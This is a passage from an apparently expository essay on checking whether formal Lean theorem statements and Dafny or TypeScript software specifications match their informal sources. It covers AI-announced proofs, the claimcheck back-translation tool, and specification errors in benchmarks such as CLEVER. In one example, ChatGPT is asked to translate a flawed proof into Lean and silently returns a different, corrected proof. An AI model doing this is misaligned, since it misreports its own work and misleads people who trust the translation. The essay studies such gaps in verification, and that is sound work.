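(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94.

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The second bracket measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance.

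This formula assumes that the judgments are independent, but those by the same reader are not, because readers differ in skill. If each reader uses only one format and judges m bad statements, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between two judgments by the same reader.

A small study gives a rough idea of r, though its participants wrote formalizations rather than reviewing them. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026), seven people each formalized six problems, half of them with AI tools. The tools raised the chance of a correct formalization by 30 percentage points, but with only 42 attempts the 95% confidence interval ran from 10 to 50 points. Differences between participants had a standard deviation of 0.20. The variance of a yes-or-no result is at most 0.25,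 so r was at least 0.2² / 0.25 = 0.16. If r is 0.16 and each reader judges six bad statements, each format would need about 169 judgments, or 29 readers, for a total of 87 readers across the three formats.

A more efficient design would have every reader use all three formats, on different statements. Each reader could judge twelve statements, four in each format, with two of the four bad. Forty-seven readers would then supply the 94 judgments of bad statements per format. If the experimenters rotate the formats so that each statement appears equally often in each, differences in readers' skill and statements' difficulty largely cancel out. Differences in difficulty matter too, because Collins and colleagues found more variation between problems than between people. The trial would still need more readers if some people benefit from renderings much more than others do. Twelve statements may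 also be too many for one sitting, since participants in Kaufman and Murali's pilot began to lose attention after ten short assertions.

Those 47 readers cover only one type of reader, and a full trial would need another 47 for each of the other two types. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics will be the hardest to find. *FormalTCS* had five experts, all members of its own research team. It would be easiest to start with mathematicians who can't read Lean, because there are many of them and a rendering should make the largest difference to them. Their results with code alone would show how often they guess correctly.

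False alarms need as much attention as errors found, because a rendering could simply make readers more suspicious of everything. Suppose renderings raise recall from 40% to 60% but also raise the share of good statements that readers reject from 10% to 30%. In a collection of 1,000 statements of which 14% are bad, reviewers would find 84 errors instead of 56 but raise 258 false alarms instead of 86, so precision would fall from 39% to 25%. Reading time also matters. If reading the code and the rendering takes twice as long as reading the code alone, a project might do better to have a second person read the code.

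For testing experts, the most informative formal statements would be those whose errors don't show in the rendering. A careful reader with both the rendering and the code should find as many of these errors as one with only the code. If experts with both find fewer, they have been relying on the rendering instead of checking the code.

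## Reading the statement behind an announced proof

A newly announced theorem is harder to check than a benchmark item, because its formal statement may rest on definitions that an AI wrote days earlier and that nobody outside the project has read. But there is usually only one statement to check, so a reader can spend much longer on it.

Such announcements have become common because formalizing a proof now takes little work. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that formalizing and verifying the proof took 17 hours. On 6 October the company released 722 more papers, many with Lean code, on 372 open problems.

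### Buzzard's questions

In November Kevin Buzzard, who runs the blog Xena, published four questions to ask about a Lean repository, especially an AI-written one, before calling its theorem correct. The first two are whether the Lean statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles. For many of the papers in OpenAI's collection, nobody had yet answered all four. Buzzard had no reason to think any paper would fail, and pointed out that anyone was free to do the tests. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) had made a similar point four days after the release, when no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

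Of the 290 theorems in the collection that come with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 (13%) where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same defect. Back-translation should work well on such cases, because a blind translation of the code would describe a visibly different theorem from the paper's.

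Answering the second question can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only when people have read, criticized and absorbed it, and that hundreds of unread proofs use up the attention this requires. They list specification as one of three basic flaws in automated proof-solving. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Both objections apply more to proofs than to statements. Reading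 a theorem's statement won't explain why the theorem is true, but the statement is often short enough for readers to judge for themselves.

### How much there is to read

The amount of reading needed to check a formal statement depends on the definitions behind it and hardly at all on the length of the proof. Hales mentions an AI-written proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that was later pruned from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. Such pruning need not change the statement.

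| Theorem | What a reader must understand beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Zero-free strip for the zeta function | A nine-line statement |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown | The final theorem and seven definitions |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Over 10,000 lines |

The first of these comes from OpenAI's collection and states that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues see little opportunity to rig the statement, because it uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Mathlib has to give it some value there, and if that value were 0, the formal statement would be false. Mathlib's value is about −0.98, so this problem does not arise.

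The classification is much harder to check. It lists all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The company Axiom proved it in Lean using definitions from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and he thought the existence of a proof was by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

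The existence of a proof is evidence against some errors in the definitions but not others. Suppose the theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition removed a genuine group from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But if it added groups that don't belong, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove. In the worst case, one overly broad definition could cover every finite simple group and make the theorem trivial. Test lemmas would help here, such as proofs that each sporadic group is simple and has the right number of elements.

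### The Navier–Stokes statement

The Clay Mathematics Institute's Navier–Stokes prize problem asks for a proof of one of four statements. (A) and (B) say that, with no external force, every smooth starting velocity leads to a solution that stays smooth for all time. (C) and (D) say that for some smooth starting velocity and smooth force, no such solution exists. (A) and (C) concern fluid filling all of space, while (B) and (D) concern flows that repeat periodically in space. OpenAI proved (C) and (D).

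OpenAI adapted its formal statement from one already in *Formal Conjectures*, changing only the imports, attributes, namespace and notation. These changes should not affect the meaning, although changing notation sometimes can. A reader can put both versions in one file and prove in Lean that each implies the other, which should take only a few lines if nothing of substance has changed.

OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the description of its Lean repository, states in words the theorem for all of space: for every positive viscosity, there are smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no global smooth solution has uniformly bounded kinetic energy. This summary agrees with (C), but it can't replace a blind rendering because the prover's own team wrote it.

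The formal statement is weaker than the main theorem of the accompanying paper, OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*. In that theorem, the fluid starts at rest, the force is zero outside a bounded region of space and time, and the velocity becomes unbounded as time approaches 1. (C) includes none of this and asserts only that suitable data exist for which there is no lasting solution. A rendering of the formal statement would therefore match the Clay problem but lack several of the conclusions in the paper's theorem. As with Erdős Problem 124, the verdict depends on which text is the source, and the source for checking the claim to have settled the prize problem is the Clay text.

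The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls forcing the crux, and speculates that OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize reflects how the company rates its result against the formal criteria. The official version of (C) allows a force, so a formal statement with a force is faithful to it. But the theorem doesn't settle whether a fluid can blow up without one, so a good rendering should make the force hard to overlook.

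### Whether the Lean proof follows the paper

A formal statement can be faithful even if the formal proof differs from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's result. In their opening example, they gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, based on the wrong factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the roots corrected. The theorem is true, but the Lean proof does not support the argument it was supposed to translate.

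They then describe two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. The first concerns the inverse of a differential operator. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the output using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean lemma uses m + 5. The Lean lemma is weaker, so it does not verify the paper's estimate.

The paper's count is nevertheless right. If we split the input into waves with frequency k, taking m derivatives of the output multiplies the size of each wave by at most about |k|ᵐ, and inverting the operator adds another factor of 1 + |k|. If the input has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink like (1 + |k|) to the power −(m + 4). The product shrinks like (1 + |k|)⁻³, and in two dimensions the sum of these terms over all frequencies is finite because the exponent is below −2. The Lean proof assumes one more power than it needs, but this doesn't affect the final theorem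 because the functions are smooth and have derivatives of every order.

The second mismatch is in the argument that two solutions with the same force and starting velocity must be equal. The proof uses this step to get from one exploding flow to the claim that no lasting solution exists. Bastounis and colleagues show that the paper and the Lean code bound the same integral with different inequalities. The Lean bound includes an extra term that measures how sharply the difference between the two velocities varies.

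These examples show that checking the Lean code does not check every step of the paper, but they are not evidence against the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. A press report published on the Greek site Techmaniacs, *OpenAI* (Amprazis, 2026), was less careful and presented the discrepancies as casting doubt on the proof's validity. A direct reply from OpenAI is hard to find.

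Back-translation helps answer the first question, whether the formal statement is faithful, but is much less help with the second. A rendering of the operator lemma would show "m + 5" where the paper has "m + 4". But to confirm the whole paper, a reader would have to render every lemma and the reasoning that connects them, then compare it all with the original. Bastounis and colleagues reject this as a shortcut because someone must still check that the rendering matches the formal proof and that its reasoning matches the original. They are right about long proofs. Checking only the final statement is a far smaller job, and that statement is all a reader needs in order to know what has been proved.

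### The argument from ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can always translate mathematics faithfully. In their example, a textbook author lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in a fixed number of variables and picks one, p. The author then defines N as the least natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

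The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if there is such an n. They prove that, when k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial whether such an n exists. Even an algorithm that could look up whether any given program ever stops (the halting problem) would fail. More elaborate versions of the example get harder without limit. They conclude that a translator that must either translate faithfully or decline would have to solve problems beyond any fixed level of difficulty.

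The theorem is about a single procedure that has to work for infinitely many inputs, and it implies nothing about how hard any particular input is. The paper's example is the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, which always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. N therefore doesn't exist, and the proof takes one line.

A translator can also avoid deciding whether N exists by writing that assumption into the statement, as in "there is a least such n, and the number r defined from it satisfies the identity". If no such n exists, this formal statement is false, which is a fair translation of a textbook that wrongly assumed N exists. The question only has to be settled when someone tries to prove the statement. The impossibility result depends on requiring the translator to refuse whenever the source refers to something that doesn't exist.

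In the example's printed Lean version, N is defined with an operation that returns the least element of a set, or 0 if the set is empty. Lean then proves the identity with r = 1 even though N doesn't exist. This is a hidden error like truncated subtraction, and a rendering exposes it by including "or 0 if there is none".

A project at Meta supports their case better than the theorem does. In May 2026 Meta's researchers released ATLAS, which Hales counts among the year's milestones and describes as the autoformalization of a large part of 26 textbooks. Lean users then read some of the statements. One of them, Jack McCarthy, could not find any accurate statements in a book for which the project claimed to have formalized 56% of its target statements. Another found that the successes in the algebraic geometry book were results already in Mathlib. These readers commented on individual books and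 did not audit all 26, but the project had relied mainly on other AI systems to check its statements, and those checks evidently missed many errors.

### Statements vetted in advance

Instead of examining a prover's statement afterwards, one can give the prover a statement that other people wrote and vetted beforehand. The Navier–Stokes result used this approach, as did the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (that certain polynomial maps always have polynomial inverses) and the result on the Hopf problem (whether the six-dimensional sphere can be a complex manifold).

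Agreeing on the formal statement before anyone submits a proof has two advantages over back-translation. The people who write the statement don't know what the eventual proof will look like, so they can't adjust the statement to suit it. And one careful review serves every later attempt, since software can check that a submission proves exactly the agreed statement. Lean's leaderboard for AI formalization works this way. People review new problems before release, and a program called comparator checks the solutions. In a December 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute said that Elliot Glazer wanted a separate file for each open problem. Anyone claiming a solution could paste it into Lean's online editor, which would show at once whether they had changed the statement or added axioms.

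A statement written early can still be wrong. In January 2026 someone claimed a Navier–Stokes proof using a formal statement from a public collection. According to the Zulip Chat Archive, Tomas Skrivan remembered the collection as mostly AI-generated and thought the statement was wrong. One of his examples was that a solution came with a time T that had to be a real number, which rules out infinity, whereas the Clay problem is about solutions for all time.

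A subtler mistake is to formalize the whole prize problem as "(A) or (B) or (C) or (D)". *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* deliberately omits this statement because it is trivially true. If (A) is false, then some starting velocity with zero force has no lasting smooth solution. Since (C) allows zero force, it holds for that viscosity, and rescaling the flow extends it to every other viscosity. Either (A) or (C) must therefore be true, and the proof involves no fluid dynamics. Translated back, the combined statement would read "at least one of these four statements holds", which would look much like the Clay Institute's request for a proof of one of the four, even though the institute wants to know which.

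The same project's September 2026 review found its statements of the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem incomplete, so neither is yet a valid target. Advance vetting works only for problems that somebody has already thought to formalize. If an AI system both invents and proves a theorem, people have to check the statement afterwards, by back-translation or by reading the code directly. Blind back-translation can also help people vet a statement before anyone tries to prove it.

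### An order of reading

The check starts with the final theorem. For (C), it has the form "for every viscosity there are data with no solution". Dropping a condition on the data makes this easier to prove, because more data qualify. Adding a condition on solutions also makes it easier, because there are fewer solutions to rule out. A reader should therefore look for missing conditions on the starting velocity and force, and for extra conditions on what counts as a solution.

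A blind rendering usually omits comments and names that give away the problem. This matters here because a name like `navier_stokes_breakdown_R3` can lead a model to recite the Clay problem instead of translating the formal statement.

Next, read each definition that the theorem uses. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* displays those from *Formal Conjectures*.

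| Definition | What Lean requires | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Starting velocity | Smooth and divergence-free, with every derivative decaying faster than any power of distance | No condition is missing |
| Force | Smooth for all t ≥ 0, with every derivative decaying in space and time | No condition is missing |
| Solution | Satisfies the equation for all t ≥ 0, stays divergence-free, has the given starting velocity, and is smooth in velocity and pressure | No condition is extra |
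| Energy | Finite at each time, with one bound for all times | No condition is extra |

The requirement that the force be smooth is especially important. The equation gives the force in terms of the velocity, the pressure and their derivatives, so a smooth solution has a smooth force. If the definition allowed a force with a sudden jump, no smooth solution could exist for that force, and (C) would follow immediately.

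The next check is for default values. Lean takes the derivative of a function to be 0 where the function isn't differentiable, so a velocity that isn't differentiable could count as divergence-free, but the separate smoothness conditions exclude this. Mathlib's integral likewise returns 0 for a function that can't be integrated, so a flow with infinite energy could appear to have zero energy. The definition excludes this by requiring the square of the velocity to be integrable at each time. The time derivative at t = 0 is one-sided, which is correct because the problem has no negative times.

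The file also contains test lemmas for the divergence, which measures how much a flow spreads out at a point. They show that it is 0 for a constant field and behaves properly under addition and scaling. A faulty definition that always returned 0 would pass them all. A better test is the field v(x) = x, whose divergence in three dimensions should be 3. Here the definition is short enough to check by eye, and it is the usual one.

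Some differences from the source turn out to be correct. In the periodic case, (D), the Lean statement requires a solution's pressure to be periodic as well. An extra condition on solutions like this should arouse suspicion, and it is missing from the main text of the Clay problem, but the institute's published corrections include it. The reader therefore needs the corrected text to avoid mistaking the condition for an error.

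The last step is to compile the code and have Lean list the axioms that the final theorem depends on. An ordinary Mathlib proof uses at most three, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. For readers more used to set theory, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner showing that standard set theory can be encoded in a type theory like Lean's, and that this type theory can be encoded in set theory with some additional large infinite sets. Any axiom beyond those three needs an explanation, and `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing. An author could declare a theorem from another paper as an axiom instead of proving it. Even a perfect translation of the final theorem would not reveal this, because the statement doesn't include the axioms its proof uses.

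## From theorems to software specifications

Verified software has the same weak point as formal mathematics. A verifier can prove that code meets its specification, the formal description of what the program must do, but it can't check whether the specification is what the author wanted. Back-translation works as it does for theorems, except that the specification replaces the formal theorem statement and the source text is a requirement in English, such as "sort the list".

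### A sorting routine

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each method has a contract, in which `requires` introduces what must be true before the method runs and `ensures` introduces what must be true afterwards. Here is a contract for a sorting method.

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
```

`seq<int>` means a list of integers, and `|b|` is the length of b. A literal rendering of the specification is "given any list of integers a, the method returns a list of integers b in which no element is larger than a later one". This doesn't require b to have any connection to a. As *claimcheck* points out, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets the specification, because an empty list has no elements out of order. The specification is therefore weaker than the requirement, and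 Dafny will verify this program as well as a real sorting routine.

Several natural repairs are still too weak. The table gives a wrong result that each would allow for the input 2, 1, 1.

| Condition added to "b is in order" | Wrong result that still passes |
|---|---|
| None | The empty list |
| b is as long as a | 0, 0, 0 |
| A number is in b exactly when it is in a | 1, 2 |
| Both of these conditions | 1, 2, 2 |
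| Each number occurs in b as often as in a | None |

The last condition, `multiset(b) == multiset(a)` in Dafny, completes the specification. But a translator aiming for natural prose could write "b contains the same elements as a" for either the third row or the last, which would hide the difference between them.

### How claimcheck works

Nada Amin, a computer scientist at Harvard and the company Midspiral, built a tool called claimcheck to automate this comparison. Midspiral announced it on 18 February 2026 in *New open tool*, where fernanda calls the difference between what a proof guarantees and what its author wanted "the intent gap".

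The tool makes two calls to language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 receives the specification, without the requirement, and describes in English what the specification guarantees. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares this description with the requirement, and either confirms the match or disputes it and names the discrepancy. In the current version, Sonnet is not given the specification itself. In one of the printed runs, a method should remove the front element of an array a and return the rest as c. The contract assumes that a is not empty and guarantees the following:

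```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

The slice starts at position 0 and stops before the last position, so it drops the last element instead of the first. The correct slice is `a[1..]`. Haiku wrote that c contains "all elements except the last one", and Sonnet disputed the match.

The tool sorts discrepancies into four types, which Socket's *Generate Guarantees and Run Claimcheck* lists in its instructions for AI coding agents. A sorting method can illustrate all of them:

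- Tautology: the specification promises only that b has at least 0 elements, which is true of every list.
- Weakened postcondition: it promises that b is in order but not that b has the elements of a.
- Narrowed scope: it covers only lists with at most one element.
- Wrong property: it puts the list in decreasing order.

The same instructions address a problem that also arose with textbooks, where several formal theorems can together cover one source theorem. If a requirement depends on several lemmas, the agent must write a new lemma that proves the whole requirement, and claimcheck then examines only that lemma. Dafny thus checks that the separate lemmas together prove the whole result, which Meek and colleagues left to their judge.

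When claimcheck marks a match as disputed, the agent may propose changing the Dafny code or the wording of the requirement, and the user has to agree. Changing the requirement is sometimes right, because seeing what they asked for often helps people work out what they want. But it can also weaken the requirement until it matches a poor specification. Someone auditing a benchmark can't change the olympiad problem to match its formal statement.

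A later version of the tool checks TypeScript functions. In an example on Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck* page, the requirement is that a function "clamps x into the inclusive range [lo, hi]" and that the result never falls outside it. The specification assumes that lo is at most hi, and guarantees that the result is at least lo and at most hi. This specification has the same fault as the sorting contract, although the page presents `clamp` as its faithful example. Clamping x means leaving it alone if it is already in the range and otherwise moving it to the nearer end, but a function that always returned lo would meet the specification. A careful reader could catch this from a literal rendering, "if lo is at most hi, the result lies between lo and hi", because it doesn't connect the result with x. The fault is probably easier to miss because the specification exactly matches the second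 half of the requirement.

The first published test used 36 pairs, each made up of a requirement and a Dafny lemma, and eight of the pairs were deliberately wrong. According to its README, *claimcheck* gave the right verdict in 104 of 108 cases (96.3%) over three runs. A version that translated and compared in a single prompt got 31 of 36 right (86.1%), and the coding agent Claude Code got 25 right (69.4%).

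A program that confirmed every pair would have scored 28 out of 36, or 78%, so Claude Code did worse than that baseline. The README doesn't separate claimcheck's four mistakes into missed errors and false alarms. Claimcheck met 24 wrong lemmas over the three runs, so its recall was between 83%, if it missed four of them, and 100%, if all four mistakes were false alarms. But the 24 were only eight different lemmas, and the people who planted the errors had also built the tool.

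### Theorems and contracts in one test

In October 2026 the team published a much larger test, which used the same method on programs and mathematics. It has 362 Dafny items based on 62 textbook programs, and 2,872 items in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq based on PutnamBench problems. The faulty Dafny items come from CloverBench, the existing benchmark that supplied the programs. The team planted the errors in the other three languages themselves. They also rewrote about a thousand correct items without changing the meaning, for instance by adding a condition that is always true, so that a judge couldn't do well just by noticing edits.

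All 182 bad Dafny items still pass Dafny's verifier. In one, the requirement is to swap two integers, but the altered contract covers only the case where the first integer is 0. In another version of the same program, both the contract and the code leave the integers unchanged.

The main comparison is with a direct judge, in which the same Sonnet model reads the requirement and the specification together. A fairer version of this judge also receives claimcheck's list of harmless rewrites and common errors. The percentages below for good items are calculated from the published averages.

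| | Bad items caught, direct judge | Bad items caught, claimcheck | Good items flagged, direct judge | Good items flagged, claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny contracts | 92.3% | 94.5% | About 14% | About 8% |
| Lean theorems | 95.9% | 88.4% | About 30% | About 13% |

Back-translation reduced false alarms in both languages, but its effect on recall differed. On Dafny it caught about four more of the 182 errors than the direct judge did. On Lean it missed about 77 of the 665 errors, while the direct judge missed about 27. The paper reports the average of the success rates on good and bad items, and claimcheck scores best on that measure in all four languages. However, the direct judge was better for someone who mainly wants to catch misformalizations in Lean and can tolerate many false alarms.

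Success on theorems therefore didn't predict the Dafny result very closely, but the test can't show that software is the reason, because the two groups contain different kinds of error. Some Lean errors are a single changed number or a strict inequality in place of a non-strict one, which a translator can easily lose. The Dafny programs are also very short, and none of them declares a helper function.

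The Isabelle and Rocq results, where claimcheck averages 91.3% and 88.0%, are even less informative. In 92% of the bad Isabelle items and 83% of the bad Rocq ones, the planted error negates the whole statement. A judge should easily spot this, and a prover could often expose it anyway, because the negation of a true theorem is false.

The test directly supports hiding the source text. When the translator could see the requirement, claimcheck's error detection rate fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the language, while it accepted at least as many good items. This is consistent with the translator sometimes writing what the specification ought to guarantee instead of what it did guarantee. The team also found that an early version of the test had leaked the answers, because the prompts included item names such as `abs__C1`, which recorded how someone had altered the item. They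 removed these labels and discarded the results from that version.

A stronger judge benefits less from a rendering. In a second comparison, which showed the judge both the rendering and the specification, two weaker judges gained between 6 and 27 points on the average measure, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gained at most four. With the list of harmless rewrites and common errors, Gemini did about as well in a single call as with the rendering, and on Dafny it scored 95.6% without a rendering and 95.3% with one.

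Tests on planted errors may also overstate how well the method works. The *claimcheck* paper cites an earlier project, Mathesis, which tried back-translation and direct comparison on Lean statements that a model had written and people had labelled. Back-translation had an F1 score (a combination of recall and precision) of 0.65, against 0.85 for direct comparison. Mathesis used an older model, DeepSeek-V3, so the newer models in *claimcheck* may account for part of the difference between the two projects' results.

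*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes the published approach for program assertions that is most similar to claimcheck. The approach compares the two English texts clause by clause and gives the judge the method's arguments, return value and documentation. The paper warns that a successful round trip is not always a reliable sign that the original translation was correct.

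### A round trip that agrees on the wrong meaning

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translated 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, translated the formulas back into English, and then formalized that English again. A solver checked whether the two formalizations of each rule were equivalent. Before any repair, they were equivalent for 44.7% to 66.2% of the rules, depending on the model and the body of law.

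A failure doesn't prove that the first formula was wrong, since either later translation could have introduced the difference. Agreement doesn't prove faithfulness either. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and so will the second formula. The sorting contract would pass such a test because "returns a list in increasing order" translates back into Dafny as the same faulty contract. Comparing the English version with the original requirement avoids this problem, because the requirement still contains the dropped condition.

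Amrollahi and colleagues also compared each original rule with its rendering, using a small language model to detect pairs that were unrelated or contradictory. The model flagged about 16% of the rules whose formulas were equivalent and 28% of the others. Equivalence is therefore some evidence of faithfulness, though the model makes mistakes. The researchers don't claim that the method transfers to code.

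### Specification errors in CLEVER

The best record of naturally occurring specification errors comes from CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks. Each task has an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents write their own specification for each task and try to prove it equivalent to the reference. When the proof failed, the agent had to explain why. The audit found flaws in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted every finding.

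That is about the same error rate as in ProofNet. Another benchmark of verified programs has fewer errors, but still many. *claimcheck* reports that the benchmark's makers checked the specifications by hand and judged roughly one in ten too weak and another one in six a bad translation of its task.

The table lists the most common errors in CLEVER. Nobody has published renderings of these specifications, so the last column is inferred from the error descriptions.

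| Error | Specifications | What a literal rendering would show |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading of the task | 21 | A different claim, such as the midpoint of the range in place of the median |
| "And" where "if … then" belongs | 15 | "Every n is positive, and …" |
| Missing brackets | 12 | Conditions nested in an odd order |
| Missing constraint | 8 | Nothing, except that a condition is absent |
| Demands on impossible inputs | 7 | "For every integer n, the list has length n" |
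| Missing edge case | 4 | Nothing, except that a case is absent |
| Truncated arithmetic | 4 | The truncation, if the translator mentions it |
| Reading past the end of a list | 4 | The default value, if the translator mentions it |

Many of these errors also occur in mathematics, but in different proportions. In *Formal Conjectures*, syntactic errors made up 3% of the corrected misformalizations. In CLEVER, missing brackets alone made up 15% of the flawed specifications. Specifications often join several cases together, which probably creates more places where a misplaced bracket can cause an error. Suppose a function should return 0 for an empty list and the largest element otherwise, and someone writes this condition on the list xs and the result r.

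```
xs = [] → r = 0 ∧ xs ≠ [] → r = listMax xs
```

In Lean, `∧` ("and") binds more tightly than `→` ("if … then"). The line therefore means "if xs is empty, then, if r is 0 and xs is not empty, r is the largest element of xs". No list is both empty and non-empty, so the condition is always true and every program meets it. A literal translation is strange enough to make a reader stop, but a translator who tidied it up would reproduce the original requirement and hide the error.

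Other flawed specifications are easier to read but just as weak. Task 27 is to swap upper and lower case in a string. The reference specification only requires each output letter to have the opposite case from the input letter at that position, so turning "cat" into "DOG" would satisfy it. Sosso, Arora and Spitters call this an uncommon but defensible reading of the task, yet their table of errors lists the specification as flawed. Even in a careful audit, it can be hard to tell a mistake from a loose requirement.

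### What carries over

| | Theorem | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| If it is too strong | Often false, so a prover may refute it | Often impossible to meet, so no code verifies |
| If it is too weak | A proof may come suspiciously easily | Code verifies, as it is supposed to |
| Source text | Usually one fairly precise claim | A requirement that may leave cases open |
| Definitions | Mostly in a shared library | Mostly in the same project |
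| Nothing to compare | Rare | Common, because much of what people want goes unwritten |

The first two rows matter most. A verifier can show that a specification is impossible to meet, much as a disproof shows that a theorem statement is false. For example, no code can meet "Every n is positive, and …", because code can't make negative numbers positive. But code can often meet a wrong specification, and then correct and incorrect programs can both pass.

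The audit found 81 flawed tasks in CLEVER, 80 with a faulty specification and one with a faulty helper function. When the agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for these tasks and tried to prove them correct, it reported a fault in 44 and produced a program with a valid proof for another 34. Those 34 include 13 of the 17 tasks whose errors weaken the specification, for example by leaving out a constraint, but only 21 of the other 64. Proving code correct is therefore least likely to expose the errors that allow incorrect programs to pass.

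Comparing specifications worked much better. When the agent based on GPT-5.4 compared its own specification with the reference, it reported a fault in 72 of the 81 flawed tasks and raised eight false alarms, for a recall of 89% and a precision of 90%. Its verdicts played no part in deciding which tasks were flawed. The recall is somewhat too high, because an error that every agent missed would not be counted. This method translates the requirement into Lean a second time instead of translating the Lean into English, and it is a serious alternative to back-translation wherever a model can write a good specification.

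Proving two specifications equivalent doesn't reveal an error in a definition they share. Task 160 comes with a fixed helper function for evaluating arithmetic, and the rest of the file doesn't handle it properly after a division by zero. Two agents proved their specifications equivalent to the reference, but all the specifications relied on the faulty helper. A translator that didn't unfold the helper would miss the error too.

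Local definitions are a bigger problem in software than in mathematics. Mathlib's definition of "prime" may appear many times in a translator's training data, but the meaning of "authorized" in one company's code will not. The *claimcheck* README gives a simple example for the requirement that a counter is never negative.

```
lemma CounterNonNegative(m: int)
  requires Inv(m)
  ensures m >= 0
```

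`Inv` is the project's name for an invariant, a condition that should stay true as the program runs. The literal rendering is "if m satisfies `Inv`, then m is at least 0". This gives the requirement only if the counter starts in a state that satisfies `Inv` and every operation preserves it. Those conditions have to be proved in other lemmas, so the reader needs to know which other lemmas the project has proved. The translator also needs the definition of `Inv`, because the lemma would be vacuously true if somebody defined `Inv` so that no number satisfies it.

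Tests that try to satisfy the specification with a bad program carry over well, and they need no written requirement. *MutDafny* (2025) describes a tool that introduces 32 kinds of small fault into a Dafny program and reruns the verifier. If the faulty program still passes, the specification may be too weak. For example, replacing the body of the sorting method with one that returns an empty list would immediately show that its contract is too weak. This resembles the test in mathematics that looks for two provable answers to one question. But some specifications rightly allow several results, such as any of the shortest routes between two places, so a faulty program that passes is a reason to check the specification but doesn't prove that it is wrong.

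Checks for contradictions also work on software specifications, though *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) observes that most existing techniques check only for contradictions. In its example, a program searches the list 42, 43 for the number 47, and the search method's postcondition is contradictory for those inputs. Anything follows from a contradiction, including the program's next claim, that the element found is 45.

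Requirements are also looser than exam problems. One CLEVER task asks for dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy without making clear whether a single-digit month is acceptable. For 13 tasks, the auditors found that the reference was sound but the agents had chosen other defensible readings. They then asked Claude for every admissible reading of the 105 tasks on which it had not yet matched the reference under its fuller instructions. Only 15 of the 290 specifications it wrote were equivalent to the reference.

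About half of the differences between defensible readings were about the boundary of the permitted inputs, such as empty lists or negative numbers. A strict rendering would include these cases even where the requirement doesn't mention them. A judge that has to answer yes or no will then either raise a false alarm or overlook a real choice. Asking the person who wrote the requirement would be more useful, since they can often answer, whereas the author of an old competition problem is seldom available.

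Back-translation can't help with a requirement that nobody wrote down. Suppose a program sorts customer records by date, and users assume that records with the same date will keep their original order. If neither the requirement nor the specification mentions this, the rendering will still match the requirement. The TypeScript version of claimcheck reports a "gap" when a written requirement has no corresponding specification, but it can't detect an unwritten one. Mathematics has such errors too, as with Ben Green's question about large N, but there an expert can often recover the missing condition from the conventions of the field, while a new program may have no such conventions.

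### A fairer test in mathematics

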